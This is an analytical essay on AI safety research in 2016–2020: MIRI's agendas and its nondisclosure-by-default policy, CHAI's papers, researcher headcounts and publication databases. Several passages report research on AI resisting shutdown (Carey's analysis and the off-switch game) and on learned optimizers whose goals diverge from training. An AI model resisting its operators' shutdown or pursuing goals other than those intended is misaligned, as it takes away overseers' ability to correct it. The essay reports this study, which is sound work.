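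MIRI made the most progress on logical uncertainty, the subject of most of the results that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. This work looked for ways to assign probabilities to unproved statements that met two requirements. First, the probabilities should respect known logical relations. A calculation can't output both 3 and 7, so the probabilities of those two results should add up to at most 1. Second, they should reflect observed patterns, so someone who has seen many digits of pi should come to expect 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found an algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant then found a single method that satisfied both, which became logical induction. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) called it possibly MIRI's most significant technical result to date.

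In August 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that it would divide its time between agent foundations and a new agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Jessica Taylor led. According to a comment under *MIRI update and fundraising case*, the new agenda was meant for a pessimistic scenario in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, arrived soon and was no better understood than the deep learning systems of the time. There would then be little time to develop a new theory first.

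MIRI made little progress on the machine learning agenda. In its review of 2016, it said the work was still very preliminary and that its staff had spent much of the year writing up earlier results, which Nate Soares, its executive director, considered one of its main mistakes that year. MIRI planned to spend less time writing papers in 2017. By the end of 2017 it had cut back the agenda, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and the people working on it had moved to other projects. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than it had forecast.

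The reviewer who read the field's papers each year to advise donors worried in 2016 that the new agenda was a mistake, because mainstream machine learning researchers could do such work and MIRI had little expertise in it. A year later, the reviewer found that MIRI's publications had changed much less than the announcement suggested and were still mostly about agent foundations. Even some of the work closer to machine learning was theoretical. Ryan Carey, for example, analysed how a robot unsure of what people want might still ignore an order to shut down if it started with badly mistaken assumptions about their values. Counting half of MIRI's budget as machine learning experiments because of the 2016 announcement would therefore greatly overstate its empirical work.

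### The new research directions

While the machine learning agenda was fading, MIRI started something else. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was exploring new research directions alongside agent foundations. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described them in general terms and withheld the technical details. MIRI's staff were building software to test their intuitions, and he named three broad aims:

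- They wanted a new basis for optimization, the process by which a machine searches for good solutions. Most modern AI relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a method that was easier to understand and to direct, even if it was less efficient.
- They wanted to find parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently.
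- They wanted to experiment with problems of AI safety that were deeper than those other researchers had already tried in software.

Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares wrote that the new work approached the problems behind agent foundations from a different angle, and that someone who saw no point in logical induction would probably see no point in this work either.

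Soares called the purpose of both kinds of research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were muddled about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others later worked out. Soares thought people were still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimization", and that researchers could not safely aim a very powerful machine at a goal until they understood these ideas better.

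The new directions also changed whom MIRI could hire. Agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician, but Soares thought the new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds, even if they had no doctorate or machine learning experience. In 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. According to MIRI (2019), it had hired eight by the end of 2019, and a ninth was due to start in February. It also kept hiring for agent foundations, but much more slowly, according to MIRI (2018). Its highest-paid employee in 2019 was Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, who earned $428,513, or 7% of MIRI's spending that year.

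### Why MIRI stopped publishing most results

Soares also announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. It had already been withholding more and more of its work since early 2017.

One reason was speed. Soares thought MIRI's ideas were hard to explain and not yet very useful to anyone else. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which ran to hundreds of pages. Most scientists could skip those notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.

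Soares also feared that a better theory of safe AI might help people build more powerful AI. Some ideas carry little risk of this. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates upper and lower bounds for each result, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't make the calculation any faster. But probability theory, which can't classify pictures of cats on its own, was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares didn't think he could tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

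He said this uncertainty made researchers hold back. Several, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas before considering where they might lead. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These impressions come from people who already favoured the policy, and they don't show that closed retreats produced better ideas.

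These reasons are in some tension, because results that nobody else can use seem unlikely to speed up AI. Soares answered that an idea could lead somewhere unexpected five or ten years later, and that MIRI could put off deciding what to release. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to AGI, since MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

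MIRI still published some work, especially on agent foundations. The best-known paper of 2019 was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, two of them based at MIRI by the end of that year. It argues that training may produce a system whose goals differ from the goal its designers trained it for. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction but produced people who use birth control. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. MIRI's other releases that year included a paper on decision theory and an essay on building AI that does not rely on a model of humans.

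### Classifying work that nobody outside can see

Running software doesn't by itself make MIRI's new projects empirical. Soares wrote that their value would show mostly in abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and that the feedback engineers could expect was a proof or code that passed an automatic check for logical consistency. FLI's formal verification grants also paid for software, and they count as theoretical because the software was meant to produce proofs. Two people with full access to MIRI's code might therefore disagree about how to classify it.

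The effect on the 2019 totals is very large. The table covers only MIRI, CHAI and Ought, and counts all of Ought's work as empirical. The first figure in each range counts all of CHAI's work as empirical, and the second counts all of it as theoretical.

| Part of MIRI's spending counted as theory | Theory's share of the three groups' spending |
|---|---|
| All | 67–89% |
| Half | 33–56% |
| None | 0–22% |

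MIRI has not published how it divided its spending between theoretical and empirical research. In 2024, it said that its primary focus in 2017–2020 had been an "engineering-heavy" set of directions, so probably not all of the money went to theory. Some certainly did, because agent foundations work continued throughout. Counting half as theory is only a convenient guess.

The earlier figures for Open Philanthropy have the same problem, since they count its grants to MIRI as theoretical. If half of the 2017 and 2019 grants paid for the new directions, and these count as empirical, theory's share of Open Philanthropy's technical money outside OpenAI falls from 28% to 15% and the empirical share rises from 22% to 35%. When the grants are spread over their terms, the same assumption changes the 2019 shares from 43% theoretical and 23% empirical to about 21% and 44%. The apparent shift of this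 money towards theory therefore depends on an assumption about work that outsiders cannot inspect.

Paper counts would make MIRI look both smaller and more theoretical than it was. MIRI spent $3.66m in 2018, but the annual reviewer concluded that it had published essentially nothing that year apart from a few explanatory pieces. It was already holding results back in 2017, so a count would miss some of that year's work too. MIRI released mostly theory and kept the details of its software projects private. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) likewise called the organization's public work "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

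Reclassifying MIRI's software projects as empirical would not satisfy all the critics who think the field neglected experiments, because many of them wanted tests on neural networks. MIRI was looking for an alternative to the method that trains neural networks, and Soares wrote that MIRI was not particularly focused on these networks.

### Whether donors should pay for secret research

The annual reviewer found the policy very awkward. If donors refuse to fund secret work, researchers have a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. But if donors fund anyone who says their work is important and must stay secret, they will eventually fund a charlatan. A group might also publish nothing because it has produced nothing, or because its members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets. The reviewer thought MIRI's researchers probably believed in their work, but pointed out that talented, reclusive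 teams have often spent years on projects that failed.

As one remedy, the reviewer suggested that large donors read the private research and vouch for it to smaller donors, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. The reviewer also worried that if MIRI hid its best work, the field would look unproductive and attract fewer new researchers.

Soares had acknowledged much of this in the announcement. He listed the policy's drawbacks, including the difficulty of judging unseen work, harder recruitment, less feedback from outsiders and less help for other researchers. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought MIRI could bear them because money was less of a constraint than before. His reasoning explains why MIRI was willing to take the risk, but it doesn't help a donor tell good secret research from bad.

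It is hard to tell whether secrecy reduced donations. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that the year-end campaign raised about $601,000 of its $1m goal. Annual contributions fell from $5.5m in 2018 to $4.5m in 2019, then rose to $7.6m in 2020. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38m of the 2020 money, which could have more than offset any donations lost from smaller donors who had lost confidence.

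At the end of 2019 Soares told donors that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion, but he expected exciting results "reasonably soon". The annual reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's account of its slow progress, arguing that organisations differ more in how optimistically they describe themselves than in how well they are doing.

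A year later Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others started different experiments. MIRI spent about $19.5m on all its activities from 2017 to 2020. By 2024 its main focus was policy and communications.

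The failure supports the reviewer's complaint, because donors who read the hopeful 2019 report had no independent way to check it. Other researchers also learned little from the failure, since Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory, and his announcement gave too little detail about the work for anyone else to judge. The failure does not show that the secrecy was a mistake, however, as open research often fails too, and MIRI reported the outcome itself.

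## What the Center for Human-Compatible AI published, 2016–2019

MIRI's later research is hard to classify because outsiders cannot see it. CHAI's published work is also hard to classify, because the center's researchers often built a formal model and ran an experiment on it in the same paper. That makes CHAI's work a good test of whether it makes sense to divide research into theory and experiments.

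Stuart Russell founded CHAI with the help of a five-year grant from Open Philanthropy, and the university announced the center on 29 August 2016 (Rice, *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*). CHAI spent about $1.45m in 2018 and $2.0m in 2019. By September 2020, it had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and five staff, with branches at Cornell and Michigan (Russell, *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, 2020). Six of the doctoral students had just joined, so CHAI was probably a little smaller in 2019.

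CHAI's researchers objected to what they called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective given to it by its designer. They wanted machines that try to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from how people behave. They formalized this idea as an "assistance game", in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows.

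### Counting the papers

The publication list at the end of Russell's report has 145 entries dated 2016 to 2019, including three books. The report also describes a much shorter selection of CHAI's main outputs, chosen to show progress on keeping machines under human control. The 17 papers in that selection from the same four years are the closest thing to a list of CHAI's research on long-term safety.

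| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 13 | 22 | 43 | 67 | 145 |
| Core safety papers | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 17 |

The selection leaves out the Cornell and Michigan groups, so 17 may be slightly too low. But the full list is far too broad for a narrow count of AI safety papers. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, wrote or co-wrote 26 of its 145 items, more than the total number of core safety papers, and most of those 26 are on game theory and the logic of causation.

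CHAI's *Research* page sorts publications by subject, which doesn't separate theoretical from empirical work either. Of the 145 items, 31 are under value alignment, 31 under human-robot cooperation, 23 under problems with several agents, 17 under imperfect rationality and nine under the foundations of rational agency. The other 34 include the books and papers on security, fairness and statistics. The core papers are spread over four of these headings, and one of these papers, on whether a machine would let people switch it off, is under the same heading as a paper on how a robot should hand someone an object.

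The dates are slightly unreliable as well. The one core paper from 2016, which introduced assistance games, appeared online in June, before the university announced CHAI. Russell had also promised this work in his application to FLI, so counts by funder and by institution would both include it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, is about when a machine has a reason to let a person turn it off. This question is part of the corrigibility problem, which MIRI had received FLI money to study.

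A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action only when U is positive, so the three choices are worth:

- act: E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible
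- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(U, 0)], the same average with every negative value replaced by 0

Waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, but waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person would block the action if it were harmful. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 more by leaving its off switch alone than by acting immediately.

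How much the robot gains by waiting depends on its uncertainty and the person's judgement. If the robot is sure that U is 10, waiting and acting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than acting is worth when e is above 0.4.

Russell accepts that a robot with badly mistaken starting assumptions could become wrongly convinced that it knows what people want, a problem Ryan Carey analysed for MIRI. Russell's report therefore presents the game as only a partial solution, but one that makes the problem easier to discuss because researchers can identify which assumption fails.

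The paper presents a model and theorems about it; no robot was built and no agent was trained. It is as theoretical as most of MIRI's papers, although it came from a group that donors usually thought of as close to machine learning.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and three colleagues, deals with rewards that leave something out. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target by following dirt paths and avoiding grass. The designer writes a reward for dirt, grass and the target and checks that it works on a training map. Later the robot encounters lava, which was not on that map. The reward doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive across the lava if that route is shorter.

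The paper's remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as the whole of it. If w is the written reward and t is the true one, the robot calculates

P(t | w) ∝ P(w | t) × P(t).

The last term is how plausible t was to begin with. The middle term is how likely a designer who wanted t would be to write w, and it is high when w produces behaviour on the training map that scores well under t. The training map had no lava, so w would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmless or disastrous. The robot therefore remains uncertain about how bad lava is.

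Uncertainty about the lava's value would not be enough to keep the robot off it. Suppose crossing saves 4 points of travel, and the lava is equally likely to be worth +20 or −20. Crossing still gains 4 points on average. To go around the lava, the robot also has to plan for the worst of the rewards it considers plausible, under which crossing loses 16 points. This caution will also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless.

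In tests on small grid maps, robots that took the written reward literally drove over lava much more often than robots that used the new method. Carroll (2018) pointed out in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* that the method needs so much computation that researchers could use it only in simple gridworlds. It also assumes that a person can write a nearly optimal reward for the training setting, which may be impossible for a task like running an economy.

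Whether these tests count as experiments is debatable. The researchers designed the maps, and anyone who accepts the formula could predict that a cautious robot would avoid the lava, so a critic could fairly call the tests illustrations of a theory. But the exact calculation was too difficult even on a small grid, so the researchers had to approximate it, and they could find out whether the approximation was good enough only by running the program.

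### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and five colleagues, tested trained neural networks with human partners. It contrasts cooperation with competitive games such as chess, where a program can become very strong by playing against copies of itself, and a human opponent's mistakes only make it easier to win. In a cooperative game, a program trained with its own copies learns to rely on a partner that behaves exactly as it does, so the program and a human partner may both do badly when the person does something else.

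"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" (2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained one agent with this imitation as its partner, and others with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

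The agents that had trained without human data did very well with each other but much worse with a stand-in for a human player. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with an imitation of a human player scored significantly better on average than the other two kinds. The imitation did not learn from its partner as people do, so the result suggests that even a crude model of human behaviour is useful.

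The kitchen study is an experiment by any definition, but its connection with catastrophe is the weakest of the three. Its agents only had to avoid getting in someone's way, whereas the off-switch game is about a machine that might resist its operators. A strict critic might drop the paper from the narrow count. CHAI included it among its main outputs because it was one of the first studies of assistance games with real people.

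### Sorting the papers

The next table sorts 94 of the 145 items by their main result, so a theoretical paper with a small demonstration, such as the one that introduced assistance games, still counts as theoretical. The table leaves out the other 51 items, which are mostly psychology, statistics, security and fairness.

| | Theoretical | Toy environment or small simulation | Larger simulations, trained networks, robots or people | Total |
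|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety papers | 5 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| Other value alignment and human-robot papers | 2 | 5 | 40 | 47 |
| Other papers on several agents or rational agency | 22 | 6 | 2 | 30 |

The counts in the lower two rows are based largely on papers' titles and could be off by several papers. The counts in the top row are more reliable, but most of the eight papers in its middle column both introduce a new model or algorithm and test it, so they contain both theory and experiment.

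The core safety papers are 71% empirical if toy-environment tests count as experiments, but only 24% if they count as theory. How these eight papers are classified therefore determines whether CHAI counts as a mainly experimental or mainly theoretical group. Among the ordinary robotics and value-alignment papers, counting toy tests as theory lowers the empirical share only from 96% to 85%. Researchers who study self-driving cars can run tests with real drivers, but nobody in 2017 had a machine capable of seriously resisting shutdown, so researchers studying that problem often had only toy systems to test.

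Publication dates have a smaller effect. Adam Gleave and colleagues posted *Adversarial Policies* in 2019, showing that an agent could beat well-trained simulated opponents by behaving in ways that confused them. CHAI dates the paper to 2020, when it appeared at a conference. Counting it as a 2019 paper would raise the strict empirical share from 24% to 28%.

The choice of papers matters more. Across all 94, the empirical share is 69% with toy environments and 49% without them. Counting everything CHAI's members wrote about robots would make the centre look strongly empirical, and adding Halpern's game theory would make it look more evenly divided, but neither count would be much use for understanding research on long-term safety.

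The earlier estimate was that theory received 67% to 89% of what MIRI, CHAI and Ought spent in 2019, if all of MIRI's work was theoretical. If CHAI divided its spending between theoretical and empirical work in the same proportion as its core papers, the range narrows to 73% to 84%. This assumes that each paper cost about the same, but an experiment with 60 people and several trained networks probably costs more than a proof, so theory's true share may be somewhat lower.

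### Papers per dollar

The annual reviewer covered only the CHAI work that seemed most relevant. Comparing CHAI with other groups using the same reviewer's choices is fairer than using each group's own list.

| 2019 | Spending, $ million | Publications | Per $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, full list | 2.0 | 67 | 34 |
| CHAI, core safety papers | 2.0 | 8 | 4 |
| CHAI, reviewer's choice | 2.0 | 6 | 3 |
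| MIRI, reviewer's choice | 6.0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| GCRI, reviewer's choice | 0.25 | 3 | 12 |

CHAI looks about nine times as productive per dollar as MIRI using the reviewer's choices, and twelve times as productive using CHAI's core papers instead. Much of this gap comes from accounting, because a university centre, unlike MIRI, can draw on professors and students paid by others.

CHAI has not said how much of its members' pay came from its own budget, but a rough calculation suggests that much of it did not. Open Philanthropy thought in 2015 that a graduate student cost more than $60,000 a year. At that price, the 25 or so doctoral students CHAI had in 2020 would have cost over $1.5m, out of a planned budget of about $2.15m. The rest would have had to cover five staff, several postdoctoral researchers, workshops and any share of nine professors' salaries. Russell's separate grants also paid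 for some of his students' research.

Joint work inflates the ratio too. Many of CHAI's papers had co-authors paid by other institutions. One of the eight core papers from 2019 is Andrew Critch's proof about cooperating programs, which MIRI had listed among its results for 2015. Critch later took it through peer review at CHAI. MIRI therefore paid for at least part of a paper that raises CHAI's ratio.

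The ratio also leaves out useful work other than papers, such as the Alignment Newsletter, which Shah began as a CHAI student. It favours groups that write short papers over groups that run long experiments, so it is a poor guide to whether donors should have paid for more theory or more experiments.

If CHAI's research cost three times what CHAI spent, its figure based on the reviewer's choices would fall from 3 per million dollars to 1, still about three times MIRI's. But by 2019 MIRI was keeping most of its results private, so even with perfectly measured costs, MIRI's figure would reflect only the work it chose to publish.

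## How many people did technical safety research

Counting people avoids one problem with comparing groups by budget, since a doctoral student counts as one person no matter who pays the stipend. But nobody kept a register of safety researchers in these years, so several figures here are estimates from grants and announcements.

### The end of 2016

Farquhar's article for CEA counts researchers at the largest groups. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, and DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers. The DeepMind figure came from anecdotes about hiring, and the company had not confirmed it, but it fits a public announcement by Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, quoted in Business Insider, that she had joined DeepMind's safety group along with two other people.

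Farquhar also wrote that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs" (full-time equivalents). The three companies had 4 to 7 researchers if that figure is for each laboratory, or 3.5 to 5.5 if it is for both together. The first reading seems more likely, because Tang, Clark and Brockman's *Team update* lists Paul Christiano among the former interns who had joined OpenAI full-time, and he alone would make up most of a combined 1.5.

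Farquhar gave no headcount for FHI or for the academics with FLI grants. Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans both did technical work at FHI, so a reasonable guess for FHI is two or three people. The academics spent $1.22m in 2016, which gives a rough idea of their number. Open Philanthropy thought a graduate student cost more than $60,000 a year, so the money could pay for at most 20. At $100,000 per person, roughly the rate in Percy Liang's later grant, it would pay for 12. A professor who spent one day a week on the project counts as a fifth of a person.

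| End of 2016 | Researchers | Share of people | Share of technical money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | 23% | 39% |
| Company laboratories | 4–7 | 18% | 34% |
| University grantees | 12–20 | 52% | 26% |
| FHI | 2–3 | 8% | counted under strategy |
| Total | 25–37 | | |

(The shares of people use the middle of each range, and rounding keeps the columns from adding up to exactly 100%.)

The total is consistent with what 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017, that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. The total could still be too high for a narrow count. Open Philanthropy feared that some university researchers might only relabel work they were already doing. If half of the university researchers had done this, the middle of the range would fall from 31 people to 23.

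### The end of 2019

MIRI told donors at the end of 2019 that one more recruit would bring its research team to 20, so it had 19 at the time, including one on a six-month trial. The team had grown by eight since the end of 2017, but MIRI's *2018 in review*, published in May 2019, had reported only three of those additions. Farquhar's 2016 count covered research fellows, while MIRI's later figure covers all research staff, and MIRI had wanted most of its new recruits to be software engineers.

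CHAI had about 24 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in 2019, but only eight of its 67 publications that year were core safety papers. The students and postdocs were equivalent to eight full-time safety researchers if they spent a third of their time on safety, and 24 if they spent all of it. CHAI's nine faculty investigators add about two more if each spent a fifth of their time on safety, the share Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan planned for their own grant.

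The only figure available for the companies is the 15 to 40 researchers assumed earlier to estimate their spending. OpenAI's safety team had four subteams by April 2019 (Irving, *Safety at OpenAI*, 2019). If each subteam had three to five people, the team would have had 12 to 20 members. The upper figure of 40 is probably too high, because a count for 2022 gave DeepMind and OpenAI 20 researchers each, and at least one of those teams probably grew between 2019 and 2022.

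| End of 2019 | Researchers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 19 | MIRI's own count, including engineers |
| CHAI | 10–26 | A third to all of the students' and postdocs' time, a fifth of the professors' |
| Other university grantees | 17–28 | $1.7m from Open Philanthropy, at $60,000–100,000 per person |
| Ought | 4–7 | $1.0m, at $150,000–250,000 per person |
| Company laboratories | 15–40 | Assumption |
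| FHI | 3–6 | Guess from its technical papers |
| Total | 68–126 | |

The total may be slightly too high, because some of Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellows may also have been at CHAI and been counted twice. But it leaves out independent researchers, which would make it too low.

In a 2020 essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, since late 2018. Of these, 37 worked on safety full-time. The essay also gives a figure of about 110 researchers whose 2019 publications the annual reviewer covered. The 37 is surely too low for the whole field, since many machine learning researchers published elsewhere, while the 110 includes people who spent only part of the year on safety. A total of about 100 is therefore plausible, roughly three times the 2016 figure.

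### Why people and money give different answers

The table below sets the 2019 headcount against spending. The ranges come from varying the company figures, with every other group at its midpoint.

| 2019 | Share of technical money | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Company laboratories | 28–67% | 18–37% |
| MIRI | 17–37% | 17–22% |
| Universities, including CHAI and FHI | 13–29% | 41–53% |
| Ought | 3–6% | 5–7% |

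Measured by spending, the companies look much larger than they were. A company researcher cost at most about 60% more than one at MIRI, assuming a company cost of $300,000 in 2016 and $300,000 to $600,000 in 2019. MIRI spent about $250,000 per research fellow in 2016 and about $370,000 per researcher in 2019, including its offices, events and other staff. The usual explanation for the companies' apparent size, that they paid far more than non-profits, may be true of some individuals but doesn't hold for MIRI as a whole.

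Universities spent much less per researcher than MIRI or the companies did. A university grant could support a researcher for $60,000 to $100,000 a year, and a company could spend as much on one researcher as a grant would on three to ten. Comparing budgets therefore understates the universities' share of researchers more than that of any other part of the field, and overstates the shares of MIRI and the companies.

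### Theory and experiments by headcount

In 2016, the split between theory and experiments was similar whether measured by people or by money. Theory had 57% of the people and 53% of the money, assuming that everyone at MIRI and FHI did theory, everyone at the companies did experiments, and the academics had the same mix of projects as FLI's technical grants outside MIRI, with mixed projects split evenly. The academics divided their work almost equally, so giving them more weight moves theory's share closer to half.

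By 2019 the two measures had diverged. The next table uses the midpoint of each group's range, splits CHAI and the other university researchers about evenly between theoretical and experimental work, and again counts all company work as experimental.

| How much of MIRI's work was theory | Theory's share of people | Theory's share of money |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 34% |
| Half | 36% | 23% |
| None | 26% | 11% |

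In 2019, the theoretical share of the field was about 12 to 15 percentage points higher when measured by people than by spending. The middle row is a reasonable guess because MIRI started software projects after cutting back its machine learning agenda, which it had done by the end of 2017. Leech wrote that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on that agenda, but this adds little support for the middle row because it probably reflects MIRI's original plan.

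Company researchers also did not only run experiments. OpenAI's four subteams studied how to learn from people's answers to questions, how to interpret neural networks, how to make systems robust, and how networks improve as they grow. Irving spent most of the talk on a proposal from the subteam that worked with human answers. In "debate", two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which said the most true and useful things. This is meant to let a person judge an argument about a question that would be too hard to answer alone.

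Part of the case for debate is a theorem. Debate between perfect players can settle every problem in the class PSPACE if the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays practical as problems get bigger). PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it includes many that no polynomial-time algorithm could solve unaided. The theorem doesn't establish whether real people are good enough judges. Irving proposed testing this on questions with known answers, by increasing the reward for successful lies until honest debaters start to lose. OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to run experiments with people.

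If company researchers spent a fifth of their time on work like the theorem, theory would account for 41% of the people and 34% of the money in the middle row.

The absolute numbers are better evidence of neglect. At the end of 2016, the equivalent of about 13 people were doing safety experiments, with university researchers contributing more than half of that time. The three company laboratories had perhaps five or six. By the end of 2019, the total across all groups was between 50 and 70, so the complaint that hardly anyone was running safety experiments fits 2016 much better than 2019.

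### Beside the rest of machine learning

About 8,500 people attended NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2018. There were about 100 safety researchers a year later, or one for every 85 of those attendees. Attendance is an imperfect measure of the profession's size, since it includes students and recruiters and leaves out researchers who didn't go. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, which would make the narrowly defined safety field about a thousandth of the total.

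Leech's purpose was to show that this comparison exaggerates how neglected safety was, because some of those academics did useful work without calling it AI safety. He estimated the relevant fraction of academic AI research as

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL),

where C is the fraction of research that aims to make AI more capable, CS is the part of that which also helps with short-term safety, S is the fraction that is about short-term safety already, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that will also help with far more advanced systems.

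The values in this example are illustrative, not Leech's. If C is 80%, CS and S are each 5%, and SL is 10%, the fraction is 0.4% + 0.5% = 0.9%, or 810 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that such work was 80% less useful per person than deliberate safety research, so these academics would be equivalent to 162 deliberate safety researchers, more than the whole narrow field. If SL is 1% instead, they would be equivalent to only 16. The broad count could therefore be much larger or much smaller than the narrow one, depending on SL, which nobody knows how to measure.

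Commenters on the essay mostly thought Leech's discount was too small. One argued that the core problems need focused attention and that people pursuing other goals will rarely solve them. Another pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities employ many people who study animals. These are good objections to treating adjacent research as a substitute for safety work. They are weaker against the claim that safety groups could leave some experiments to others, since an experiment on robustness can produce a useful result whatever its author's motive.

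### Later counts

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated about 400 people (90% range 200 to 1,000), three quarters of them in technical research. Hilton combined three estimates of the number of technical researchers, 196, 580 and 267, whose geometric mean is about 312. The 580 came from adapting Leech's model, which counts relevant academics, and the 267 from adjusting Stephen McAleese's list of organisations. Hilton's previous estimate was 300 people in total, and Hilton warned that the increase reflected a better method rather than new researchers.

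The figure of 196 came from AI Watch, a database that shows why raw lists overcount researchers. It could include someone for writing a couple of blog posts, and it also listed office managers at safety organisations. If its editor could not tell which staff at a broader organisation worked on safety, it listed all of them. By 2020 it held 778 names, so Hilton had to estimate how many people at each organisation actually worked on safety.

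A count by organisation for 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The technical total is about six times the 2019 figure, but the field had widened to include government testing institutes and work on stopping users from bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. Counts for a single company also depend on which work is included. The 2025 count gave OpenAI 15 technical safety researchers, whereas *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports a figure from Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, that covers teams writing rules for its models' behaviour and investigating problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

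Later counts are unreliable for the early years unless they allow for growth within each organisation. The 2025 count uses each group's current size for every year since its founding, so it lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010, although Farquhar found only three or four there years later. Adding up its groups by founding date gives 108 technical researchers in 2016 and 134 in 2019, an increase of only 24%. An earlier version, from 2022, has each group growing steadily from zero. This gives about 25 researchers in 2016 and 80 in 2019, much closer to the estimates from contemporary records.

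## Counting papers with bibliographic databases

Lists of papers measure research output rather than the money and people that went into it. The most careful list for the narrow field is a database of research on the safety of transformative AI. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released it in 2020, mainly to help donors compare safety organisations.

Riedel and Deibel tried to find everything that 17 organisations with an explicit interest in safety had written for formal review since 2016, including journal articles, conference papers, books, white papers and preprints. This part of their database has about 360 items from 2016 to 2020. Another 570 or so items are older papers, blog posts and work from other organisations, which they covered less thoroughly.

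Riedel and Deibel took references from review articles and from the organisations' own publication lists, then emailed the organisations to ask what was missing. Almost all replied, but small organisations replied more readily than large ones, so the database probably covers Ought better than DeepMind. Riedel and Deibel credited a paper to an organisation if an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding.

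Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was written for researchers, had real content on safety and was motivated by the safety of transformative AI. They left out papers that someone would probably have written without that concern, though one commenter, Jacob Steinhardt, disputed that they had applied this rule evenly. The rule excludes many papers. CHAI alone lists 67 publications for 2019, nearly as many as the 73 technical papers that the database has from all 17 organisations that year.

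| Technical safety items in the database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from all sources | 92 | 82 |
| With blog posts included | 125 | 161 |

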